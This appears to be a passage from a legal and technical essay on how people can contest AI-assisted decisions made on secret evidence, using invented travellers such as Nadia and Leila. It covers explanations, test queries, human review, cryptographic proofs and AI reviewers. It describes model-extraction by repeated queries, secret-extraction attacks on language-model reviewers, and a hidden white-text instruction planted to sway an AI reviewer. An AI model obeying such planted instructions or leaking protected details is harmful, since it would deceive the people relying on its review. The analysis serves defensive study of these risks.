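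It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but did not change the article, which has formally applied since August. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk have been postponed to 2 December 2027, and an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring most of their existing high-risk systems into line.

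The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine without one of the three special reasons previously required. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. These rights are similar to those in Article 22. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about religion or ethnicity.

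Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape* calls more streamlined, on 14 May 2026. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), so having a person sign off on a decision does not avoid it. Companies must keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, which would help anyone trying to reconstruct a decision. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. The date also depends on the state's attorney general finishing the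 detailed rules, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI systems and, where appropriate, to give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. The phrase "where appropriate" gives agencies a lot of discretion. DHS, for example, marked the appeal process for TSA's Answer Engine as not applicable.

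The previous memorandum (2024) required notice as well as human consideration and remedies (Abiri 2026, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*). The current memorandum has no separate duty to notify people of adverse decisions, and it is not a statute that gives them a right to sue.

### What national security removes

A government agency that stopped Nadia from flying could avoid most of these duties. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law, including member states' national security work. Where it does apply, governments can pass laws that limit the right of access and the protections in Article 22 for reasons of national or public security. Police work to prevent crime comes under a separate EU directive with similar exceptions.

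The AI Act excludes systems in so far as anyone, whether an intelligence service or a contractor, uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." Because the use must be exclusive, if an agency uses one model both to summarise intercepts and to assess ordinary visa applications, the visa work should still fall under the Act. To rely on the Act, however, an applicant would have to know which use had led to the refusal.

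In Britain, a certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that national security requires an exemption from data protection rights. Someone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. The American memorandum does not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence work and would almost certainly include the tool that summarised Nadia's messages.

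A company that claims secrecy in a GDPR case has to let a regulator or judge examine the claim. A government relying on a national security exemption may be able to avoid the duty altogether, so nobody has to decide whether it could safely have told Nadia more. One reason to treat them differently is that a court can order a company's rival to keep a formula confidential and make it pay if it breaks the order, but money cannot repair the harm if an informer is killed. That risk justifies keeping some evidence from Nadia, but it does not explain why an independent reviewer should not see it.

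The 2025 Act sets a more careful rule for British police. They may omit the usual safeguards for an automated decision when security requires it, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person does not have to request this or even know about it. Such a review could clear Nadia, but only if the reviewer opened the original chat instead of just rereading the summary.

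These exemptions also leave older rights in place, which apply whether a person or a machine wrote the accusation. If ministers used an AI summary to justify a control order, *AF (No 3)* would require them to tell the person enough about the accusation to answer it. *ZZ* entitles people relying on EU free-movement law to be told the essence of the grounds for a decision against them, even in a security case.

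### Governments that lost

A government's wish for secrecy does not always defeat a challenge. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud, and aimed it at poorer neighbourhoods. SyRI combined different agencies' records, such as those on work, debts and benefits, and flagged people for possible investigation. The government kept the risk model secret because it feared that fraudsters would adapt, and officials did not have to tell people they had been flagged.

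Civil liberties groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The groups suspected that the system learned patterns from data, while the government described something much simpler. The judges could not tell who was right because the government had not given them information they could check. They accepted that fighting fraud was important, but held that the law did too little to make the system transparent and verifiable. The government lost its legal basis for using SyRI and did not appeal, but the court did not order it to publish the model.

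The secret in *SyRI* belonged to the state but was not a national security secret, so the comparison between business and government secrecy is too simple. A welfare office that fears people will game its model is in much the same position as Houston's school district, and a court can make it choose between opening the model to scrutiny and no longer using it. When a court cannot force that choice, the reason is usually a national security exemption.

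EU judges have set limits even on screening for terrorism. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the system under which airlines give governments their passengers' booking details. Officials check these details against databases and "pre-determined" criteria for spotting people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court of Justice upheld the system but narrowed it considerably. It noted that staff who checked the software's matches in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six were wrong.

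The court barred self-learning systems that could change the criteria, or their weight, without human intervention or review, because such criteria would not be pre-determined. It also said that if nobody could work out why a program had flagged a passenger, the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

The ruling does not clearly settle whether an agency may use a model that it trains once, has staff approve and then leaves unchanged. The criteria would arguably be pre-determined, so the first reason would no longer apply. But a fixed model can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. If the court meant its point about remedies seriously, approval by staff who cannot explain the model's matches should not be enough.

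The court also held that passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, although officials need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk, in which case the judge must still have full access.

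The same court took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about a Belgian man who had been refused a security clearance. He wanted to see the police data about him, but Belgian law let him do so only through a supervisory body, which replied that it had made the necessary checks. The court held that he must be able to challenge that reply before a judge, who could examine the reasons behind it even if the man could not.

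## Can explanations or test queries replace sight of the evidence?

People might not need to see the secret file if they could find the mistake another way. Researchers have proposed that the authority either explain what would have changed the result or let the person run test cases through the system. Both can help someone whom a bank has refused a loan. But an agency stopped Nadia from flying because its software attributed her brother's words to her, and these methods won't help her much until someone tells her what she is supposed to have said.

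In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) made the legal case for giving Americans an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would supplement the regulation of whole systems in advance, which US proposals at the time mostly aimed for. Kaminski and Urban distinguished designs that fix the details beforehand, such as deadlines for complaints and replies, from those that set a general standard for others to interpret later. They also distinguished designs that focus on procedure from those that give people substantive rights.

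In the United States, a cardholder can dispute a credit card charge because her statement lists the charges, so she can see one and say that she never bought the item. Someone contesting an AI decision needs an equivalent of that statement.

### Leila's score

Suppose a border agency's model adds up points and the agency stops anyone who reaches 60. This is how it scores a traveller called Leila:

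| Item in Leila's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Three trips to a listed region, at 12 points each | 36 |
| A one-way ticket | 20 |
| Payment in cash | 15 |
| Total | 71 |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a person's data that would have changed the result. Leila would have scored 59 with one fewer trip, so the agency could truthfully write that fewer trips would have cleared her.

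But Leila made only two trips. The agency's data still includes a third that she booked and then cancelled. The letter doesn't state how many trips the agency counted, so she will probably read it as a comment on her travel habits. If it said that two trips instead of three would have cleared her, she could spot the error. But she would also have passed with a return ticket (51 points) or by paying with a card (56). The agency could have sent her either of those explanations instead, and neither would have revealed the error, because both concern facts it had recorded correctly.

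Huang and Grote describe the same difficulty with an invented mortgage applicant, Aisha. A bank refuses her because its records show too much debt for her income. If the bank tells her which ratio it would have accepted, and she knows that hers is already lower, she has found the mistake. But she may get a different explanation that doesn't reveal it. They think the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right. For Leila, that would mean showing her a list of three dated trips, which the agency may consider secret.

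### What an explanation can support

Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for contesting a decision. The person needs enough information to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone has to review the decision, though overturning it may require more.

Explanations meet this standard most easily when they show that a decision depended on something the law forbids. An applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he were white, with everything else unchanged, can demand a review without knowing how the model works. Other cases require further evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He would still have had to show that his illness lowered his result but did not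 affect his work.

The number of explanations an applicant might need grows quickly with the number of characteristics she wants to check. A model might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. The organisation also has a reason to choose the true explanation that helps her least.

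Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose the changes themselves, within a limit, with help from a case worker. They compare the case worker to a doctor treating an unexplained headache. The patient knows his own life but not which part of it matters, and a good doctor knows what to ask. This would help Behm, but it would help much less with a secret file, because a case worker who had read the file might be forbidden to ask the useful question, as special advocates are.

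They also assume, for simplicity, that a machine makes the whole decision. When an official makes the decision, as with the No Fly List, the person also needs to know how the official interpreted the machine's output.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues define a contestable decision mathematically. Let *x* be the true facts about a person, and *p(x)* the real probability that someone with those facts has the property the authority cares about, such as being a threat. The authority chooses a threshold *t* and, by its own standards, should act when *p(x)* is above *t*.

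It doesn't know either of these exactly. It has a record of the facts, *r*, and a model's estimate of the probability, *q(r)*, and it acts when *q(r)* is above *t*. The person can contest the decision on the evidence if the two rules give different answers. Either the record or the model can cause the difference. In Leila's case the record is wrong, because *x* contains two trips and *r* contains three.

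They then prove that common types of explanation cannot establish such an error, even for someone with sound common sense. In a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, they found an applicant whom their model rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 38 more. If two such similar requests deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than rejecting the smaller one.

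Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. One applicant's real chance is 20%. The model estimates 40% and rejects him, which is the right result. A very similar applicant has a real chance of 26%, but the model estimates 52% and approves her. The first applicant could point to this inconsistency, but correcting it would mean refusing her, and he still wouldn't get a loan.

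The German example came from an overgrown model that got only 68% of its test cases right, when approving everyone would have got about 70% right. A better model would probably produce fewer such oddities, but the proof does not depend on how bad the model is. It also covers two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula around a person's case to estimate which facts pushed the result up or down, and Anchors looks for a set of facts that is enough to determine the result. Each can show that the model makes a mistake about someone similar, as most models do.

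Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. If an agency could have trained 100 models in equally defensible ways, and 30 would clear Leila while 70 would stop her, then either the 30 or the 70 must be wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

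One proposal would let people see the data used about them and try a limited number of alternatives. One way they could then contest a judgment is to prove that the record is wrong and show that a new run of the model gives a different result. This challenge assumes that the model itself is sound, which an authority that relies on it can hardly dispute.

The third is a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as the dated drafts of a student whose work was flagged by cheating-detection software. With ideal models, using more information provably never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* similarly recommends letting people present factors that bear on the legal standard but that the system left out. But there may be no model that can weigh the new fact, so the person has to persuade an official that it matters.

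Nadia's record is wrong, but she cannot prove that without knowing what it contains. Comparing models would probably not reveal the error either, because they would all read the same badly labelled chat. The 30% calculation works only when the record is correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the authority wants to reach the right answer by its own standards. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides are adversaries.

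### Fifty questions

Stewart proposes a legal right to test the system. Someone who received an unfavorable decision would have 30 days to ask for access. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her data and get a score for each, with a margin of uncertainty and a ranking against other people. She would not see the model or its training data.

In an invented example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. When she instead replaces the names of older programming tools with newer ones, it rises to 0.69. The employer would then have to justify the differences to an independent adjudicator. If the employer had not kept the version of the model that scored her, the presumption would be in her favour.

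The second result is harder to interpret than the first, because the job might really require the newer tools. Stewart accepts that people will often disagree about whether two versions should get the same score, and he leaves that decision to the adjudicator. He also worries that companies will recognise test queries and answer them more fairly than real applications, much as manufacturers have cheated on emissions tests. He wants regulators to run unannounced tests of their own.

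His survey of court cases somewhat supports the idea that testing matters more than explanation. Among challengers who had access to evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to their success. All four challengers who had detailed explanations but no access to evidence lost, but this is a very small sample, and they may have lost because their cases were weak.

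### What Nadia would ask

Nadia doesn't know which sentence to change, so she could use all 50 queries and end up with a record suggesting that the system treated her fairly. The standard tests Stewart wants regulators to design, which vary things like names and dates, would not help her either.

Now suppose the agency first tells her it believes that in March she offered to deliver money to someone under investigation. She can search her phone, find the exchange and send it in. A query is then useful, because the agency can correct the record of who made the offer and run the model again. If the result stays the same, she can ask for a summary of whatever else is keeping her off the aircraft. The right to query the model therefore depends on her getting a summary first.

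The same is true of explanations. The agency might tell Nadia that she would have flown if her financial risk had been lower, if she had had less contact with people of concern, or if she had not offered to deliver money in March. All three are counterfactual explanations, but she could only protest against the first two, while the third contains an allegation she could rebut with evidence. Tarhuni could answer the vague sentence about his travel because it named a country and two years. A useful check on any explanation is whether an innocent person could support her reply with a document.

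Phrasing the allegation as a counterfactual does not make it safer to disclose. If the March date in a summary would reveal to Yusuf that the agency reads his contacts' chats, the same date in a counterfactual explanation would reveal it too.

### What twenty answers give away

Security officials have a good reason to distrust test queries. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so twenty answers can distinguish among as many as 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities.

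Suppose an agency flags money transfers above a secret limit, which could be any whole number of dollars up to 1,048,576. Someone asks whether the agency would flag a transfer of 524,288 dollars, and the answer rules out half the range. He then asks about the middle of what remains. After twenty questions he knows the limit to the dollar and can send slightly less. Many questions reveal much less than one bit because their answers are easy to guess, but a careful attacker will choose questions that split the range evenly.

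Stewart replies that real models use many facts at once. He calculates that 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical system with 10 to 50 inputs, and that searching ten inputs one at a time would use up the 50 queries without showing how the inputs interact. This is a fair answer to the fear that a rival will copy the model. It is less convincing about terrorism, because a terrorist needs only one combination that gets him through. With Leila's score, he could find it with a single query about a return ticket.

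People can also pool their queries, so twenty people with 50 queries each would have 1,000. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes an experiment by Aïvodji and colleagues in which an attacker used 1,000 queries to build a copy of a model. The copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time, even though the attacker knew only how each input was distributed separately. Each query returned a counterfactual, which reveals more than a yes or no.

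*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that one counterfactual can reveal the whole decision rule of a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A model with two inputs can be drawn as a map, with a straight border between the people it clears and the people it stops. The shortest straight line from a traveller's position to the border meets it at a right angle, so if the agency tells him exactly where they meet, he can draw the whole border. If the agency instead measures distance by adding up the changes in each input, someone trying to reconstruct the model needs one query more than the number of inputs, so eleven for a model with ten.

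A leak may also expose people in the training data. Developers can add random noise during training to hide whether a particular person's record was included, but *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that this protection can weaken substantially when the system also gives out counterfactuals. If an agency had trained a model on suspects' files, such a leak could help reveal who the suspects were.

When evidence is secret, even a one-bit answer to a test query can reveal too much. For example, Yusuf's real courier could ask the agency to rerun his case without the message he sent on Thursday. If the result changed, he would know that the agency had read the message. The agency could refuse to test anything it has not already disclosed, but then Nadia could not ask about her messages either.

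### What the safeguards cost

The simplest protection is to allow fewer queries. This most hurts the person who has no idea what went wrong and has to try one guess after another. It may also protect less than it seems to, since *SoK* points out that limits on volume become less effective as attackers learn to manage with fewer queries. Huang and Grote accept some limit to protect privacy, although each query removed makes the person less likely to find the evidence she needs.

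An authority could instead require proof before it runs a query. Leila would show that she cancelled her third trip, and the agency would run her whole corrected record once. She would learn what she needs from one yes-or-no answer, and an attacker could not test made-up trips. But if the airline had lost its record of the cancellation, she would get no query. This rule would also stop Maria from discovering that her age counted against her, because she could test for that only by submitting a false graduation year.

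Supervision is another option. Stewart proposes that licensed representatives ask the questions in sensitive fields, and Huang and Grote's case workers could do something similar. Someone has to pay these supervisors, and the person judged has to wait for them. If the supervisor works for the agency, the agency also learns which part of its case the person doubts, as the British government can from the questions special advocates send it.

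The authority can also give coarser answers. A score from 1 to 100 can carry up to about 6.6 bits of information, so replacing it with a yes or no removes most of what an attacker could learn. It also hides partial progress from the person contesting the judgment. Suppose Leila's record listed four trips, two of them false, and gave her a score of 83. Correcting one false trip would lower her score to 71, and correcting both would lower it to 59. If she tested the first correction and learned only that the agency would still stop her, she might drop a complaint that was half proved.

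### When only the model is secret

Explanations are much easier to defend when the person already knows the data and only the model is hidden. Leila could then see the false trip without help. She would still need to know how the model treats her facts, and counterfactuals and test queries are good at showing that. An organisation can produce them without publishing its code, and they are easier to understand than a table of statistics, which matters because most people who contest a decision have no expert to help them.

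Huang and Grote give the example of a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue. It rates a man called Yaojun as high-risk, with the explanation that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can accept that the model is usually accurate and still show why it is probably wrong about him. To see this, he would need some medical knowledge or a case worker who has it. But he already knows his diet and his diagnosis, and he learns from the explanation that his diet is the fact he has to address.

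## Can an independent tester check the AI's conclusion for the person?

Unlike Yaojun, Nadia can't check the conclusion about her while the agency hides the message that its software attributed to her. An official inside the agency, or a security-cleared advocate with help from engineers, could check it for her. A mathematical proof could show what the agency's computer did, and a second AI model could read the secret file and hear her side.

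| Substitute | What it sees | Whom it answers to | Can it hear the person? | Can it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official in the agency | The file, or only the summary if the agency supplies nothing more | The agency | Yes, but without revealing secrets | Yes, if the agency gives the official that power |
| Cleared advocate with engineers | The file, the model and its logs, if the court orders access | The court, while arguing for the person | Freely before reading the file, rarely afterwards | No, but a judge can act on what they find |
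| Cryptographic proof | Whether the output matches a sealed model and input | Nobody | No | No |
| AI reviewer | The file and whatever the person submits | Whoever chooses the model and its instructions | Yes, in principle | Only if the law gives its answer some effect |

### An official who checks the machine

Many laws on automated decisions rely on human review, so it matters how often people notice that a machine is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to Nadia's case. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports, such as a firm's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted mistakes in some of them. Participants could compare each suggestion with the table on their screen.

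Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which a real figure came from the wrong year or category, which is much like attributing a real sentence to the wrong speaker. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules about which figures counted. They also rejected fewer suggestions if they had to type in the right figure themselves. Officials may therefore overrule software less often if their agency makes them write a justification each time.

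People do much worse when they let a machine think for them. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. In another experiment, small payments and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Officials who review watchlists rarely get such feedback, because they may never learn which of the people they kept on the list were innocent.

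Training may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified an aircraft from its wings and tail, then saw advice and could change their answer. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that wrong AI advice led cadets to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the public took the test three years before the cadets, and the cadets did much better in practice rounds. Both groups ignored correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

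Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing any advice, which may partly explain why they resisted bad advice better than Shaw and Nave's participants did. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide first. In Nadia's case, the official would read the chat and write down who said what before opening the summary. This would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

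Volunteers may also be poor substitutes for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, likewise reports several studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations.

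AI can even make reviewers more careful if it shows them where to look. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking debt claims used an assistant that cited passages in the court file. Their accuracy rose by about five percentage points, and they worked over 25% faster. If each line of Nadia's summary linked to the message it came from, an official could check the line about the money in seconds.

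A careful official can still miss a mistake in the data. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a Dutch benefits tool whose caseworkers have the final say, and describes a hypothetical case in which one of them overlooks an out-of-date government record, so the person could lose benefits despite the review. A reviewing official also works for the agency that made the accusation, and in a no-fly case is more likely to get into trouble for clearing a terrorist than for keeping an innocent traveller off a plane.

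### An advocate who can rerun the system

A special advocate is independent of the agency and could compare the summary with the messages, but she can't test software. If the court let her bring engineers with security clearance, they might be able to test it for her.

An independent tester could do little unless the agency had kept the right records. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that governments should design their software from the start so that a court can check its decisions later, in private if necessary. Software that makes random choices needs special care, and language models usually pick each word partly at random. If the program derives all its random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, an engineer can replay them. Without such a record, an agency could run the model repeatedly and keep only the result it liked.

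For Nadia, the engineers would need:

- the original intercept, and every version of it that the agency's software produced before the summary
- the exact model, its instructions, its settings and the seed
- a log of which documents the official opened
- a way to search other travellers' files for the same error

The last item would probably meet the most resistance, because those files contain other people's secrets. But Kroll and colleagues point out that some faults show up only when many people's cases are compared. The engineers could avoid reading all the files by writing the search, letting the agency run it, and receiving only a count and a few examples for the judge.

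The tests need not take much computing. Duddu and He (2026) ran small language models on a single high-end chip in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, and each question took two or three seconds. At that speed, 200 test runs would take about ten minutes. Processing three months of messages would take longer, and a large commercial model needs many more chips, all of which would have to be on a network approved for secrets.

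Engineers with the right clearance are also scarce, and somebody other than the agency would have to employ them. Their test results would need the same protection as a special advocate's notes, because they would reveal which parts of the government's case the engineers doubted. The advocate could not overturn the decision herself. But a judge who asks only whether an official could reasonably have believed the summary might answer differently after seeing that the line about the money disappears whenever someone corrects the labels.

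### A proof that the agency ran the model it declared

Nadia could not see these tests, so she would have to trust the advocate's report of them. Cryptography could let her check for herself whether the agency applied the model it says it uses to the file it had at the time.

The first part is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Kroll and colleagues describe how an agency could use one:

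1. Before making any decisions, the agency puts its model through a formula that produces a short code and a secret key. It publishes the code, which reveals nothing about the model.
2. When it decides a case, it produces and publishes similar codes for the input and the result.
3. If the person sues, a judge can order the agency to hand over the model, the input, the result and the keys, and can check them against the codes. If anyone has altered a file since then, its code no longer matches.

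This would stop an agency from quietly replacing a bad intercept with a better one after a complaint. It would not stop the agency from sealing a meaningless file or claiming to have lost a key. A court could, however, presume that the missing file would have hurt the agency's case.

The second part is a zero-knowledge proof. It shows, without opening the three envelopes, that this model produced this result from this input. A classic puzzle shows how someone can prove a claim while keeping the details secret.

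Suppose Ana has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She wants to convince Ben of this without showing him the colouring. She swaps the colours at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and seals each country's colour in an envelope. Ben chooses a border and opens the envelopes on either side. He sees two different colours, but because Ana swapped them at random, he learns nothing about her original colouring. She swaps the colours again, seals new envelopes and lets him choose another border.

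If Ana were lying, at least one border would have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, Ben would have at least a 1% chance of finding it in each round. Her chance of going undetected for 1,000 rounds would be at most 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Proof systems for AI use more complicated mathematics to check the enormous number of calculations inside a model in a similar way.

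Kroll and colleagues add that such a proof can show other facts about a decision, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. If a program had decided Khalid's case, such a proof could have addressed part of his objection about race and religion without revealing his file.

The main practical obstacle is speed. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), one system can prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in under 15 minutes. That covers a text of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another system needs 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, so proving a 200-token summary would take more than eight hours. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the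 model's parameters and internal values, which an agency might refuse to release.

Proving time may grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving how a developer trained a model took only 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times larger. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four suppliers it examined offered proofs of a model's outputs, and that such proofs still cost far too much for commercial use with the most advanced models.

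An agency could publish the codes when it makes each decision, which takes little computation, and produce the slow proof only if somebody contests the result. Courts could apply the same method to secret decisions that people make. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a design in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to secret surveillance orders and prove that they acted consistently. The method was fast enough for the whole US federal judiciary. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes proofs that secret records comply with rules that are also secret.

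All of this concerns whether the agency followed its rules. Kroll and colleagues stress that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good one. Sealing a file also does not make its contents true. If an informer lies and the agency seals a file containing the lie, the proof will still be valid, and officials may be tempted to present it as evidence that they were right.

### An AI reviewer that hears both sides

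None of these methods lets anyone ask Karim the question that would clear him without revealing the secret. The people running an AI model could give it both his account and the secret file, then erase its memory.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model in this way as a go-between for parties who distrust each other. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what each party may give it and what it may output. The model runs in a sealed environment and retains nothing. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, but the company doesn't want to show its code. The model reads the code and can answer only yes or no.

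In Karim's case, the agency would load the informer's statement, and Karim would load his photographs, messages and receipts. Neither would see what the other had loaded. The model would output only whether his evidence casts serious doubt on the accusation.

Interviewing him would be harder, because the questions also leave the sealed environment and could reveal the dates. To avoid this, the model could ask everyone the same long list of questions, covering every month and every trip. Or it could ask nothing and search whatever the person handed over, including years of messages that no advocate would have time to read. Few people would hand over so much unless they were sure that officials could not read it. Nadia also has reason to hesitate because the messages that clear her incriminate her brother.

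Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version of such a system, although they tested it on documents and databases and did not have it interview anyone. Their models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, run in a protected part of the computer that even its owner cannot read. The hardware signs a record of which model ran, on what input and with what output. These records added less than 0.2% to the running time, so they take far less computing time than zero-knowledge proofs. But everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer, and Duddu and He did not try to defend against most attacks that extract secrets by observing the hardware.

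When Duddu and He tested undefended models with questions designed to extract protected details, 49% to 100% of the answers leaked some. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary, which reduced the rate to between 0% and 4%. The test was demanding because the attack software was told which details to extract. But if each answer had an independent 3% chance of leaking, someone who asked 20 questions would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one leak.

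The true rate of paraphrased leaks could also be higher. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers for leaks and to count the leaks that got through. If it failed to recognise a paraphrased secret when checking, it might well fail again when counting. Limiting the reviewer to yes or no answers would prevent most leaks of this kind, although an adversary could still learn something by submitting many different stories.

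An AI reviewer could share errors with the first model in the same way, especially if both came from one developer. It might also trust the first model's summary too readily. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether AI models that search software for security flaws rely too much on assurances from another tool. One remedy it tests is making the model commit to its own view first, as people can. An AI reviewer using this remedy on Nadia's file would read the messages and commit to a view before seeing the summary.

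People could also try to manipulate the reviewer, for example by hiding an instruction in a document, in white text on a white page, that tells the model to report serious doubt. Shumailov and colleagues note that, with present hardware, outsiders can fully verify the system only if the model is public, but that an attacker could then practise on his own copy until he finds a document that fools it.

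The agency could manipulate the result more easily, by choosing a lenient model or writing instructions that set an impossibly high standard for doubt. In Duddu and He's system, the owner of a document also decides in advance which details are sensitive, so an agency could mark nearly everything as sensitive. Shumailov and colleagues want the parties to agree on these choices and suggest a neutral host, but they acknowledge there is no standard for who should run such a system. A traveller trying to get off a list has little bargaining power, so a court would probably have to choose for both sides.

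A wrong answer might also be hard to detect. Shumailov and colleagues asked a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to check map-colouring puzzles like Ana's, and it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are far more capable, but a bare "no" would still give Karim nothing to challenge. It could even leave him worse off, because officials could say an independent reviewer had heard his side and rejected it.

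### Who would notice that Omar wrote it?

An official who read the chat would have a good chance of clearing Nadia, because Omar's sentence also appears there under Omar's name. But participants in Beck and colleagues' study missed nearly a quarter of comparable errors when they had only a single table to check, and this official would have three months of Arabic messages. If the agency gave him only the summary, he would have nothing to check it against.

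The advocate and her engineers would be the most likely to find the error, as long as one of them read Arabic or had an interpreter. They would be looking for mistakes, and this one is visible in the file, so they would not need to ask Nadia anything. They could then rerun the model with the right labels to show the cause, and look for other people the same fault had affected.

The cryptographic proof would not reveal the error. It would correctly show that the declared model produced the false sentence from the mislabelled chat. Proof that the agency had prepared the chat according to its usual procedure would not reveal the error either, because that procedure put Omar's words under Nadia's name.

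Given only the agency's copy of the chat, the AI reviewer might repeat the first model's mistake. If Nadia also submitted the chat from her own phone, the reviewer could compare the two versions and find that Omar had sent the message.

Karim would need the AI reviewer more than Nadia does. His alibi is not in the file, so neither an official who read every page nor engineers who reran the software would find it. A model given both the informer's dates and Karim's photographs could match the two without telling him which dates mattered.

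## What should follow when nothing more can be disclosed?

Suppose the agency that stopped Nadia cannot mention the March messages, even vaguely, without warning Yusuf that it reads his contacts' chats. If it keeps the secret, either Nadia misses her flight because of an accusation she can't answer, or the agency lets her board despite a summary it believes.

### Giving up the conclusion

In some cases, European and Canadian courts place that burden on the state through the disclose-or-withdraw rule. For AI, the rule could bar an agency from using a system's conclusion as the sole or decisive ground for doing a person serious harm if it cannot give her a summary she could answer. The agency could still treat the conclusion as a lead or search Nadia's bags because of it, but it could not detain her, deport her, end her career or keep her off aircraft for years on that basis.

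To test whether a conclusion is decisive, a judge can remove it from the file, along with everything officials derived from it, and ask whether the rest still meets the legal standard. In Nadia's file, that might leave only a plane ticket and the fact that her brother knows Yusuf. The derived material must also be removed because an official could otherwise read the summary and write "I assess that Nadia offered money" as his own judgment. The rule should also not be limited to accusations written by machines, because agencies would then have somebody retype them.

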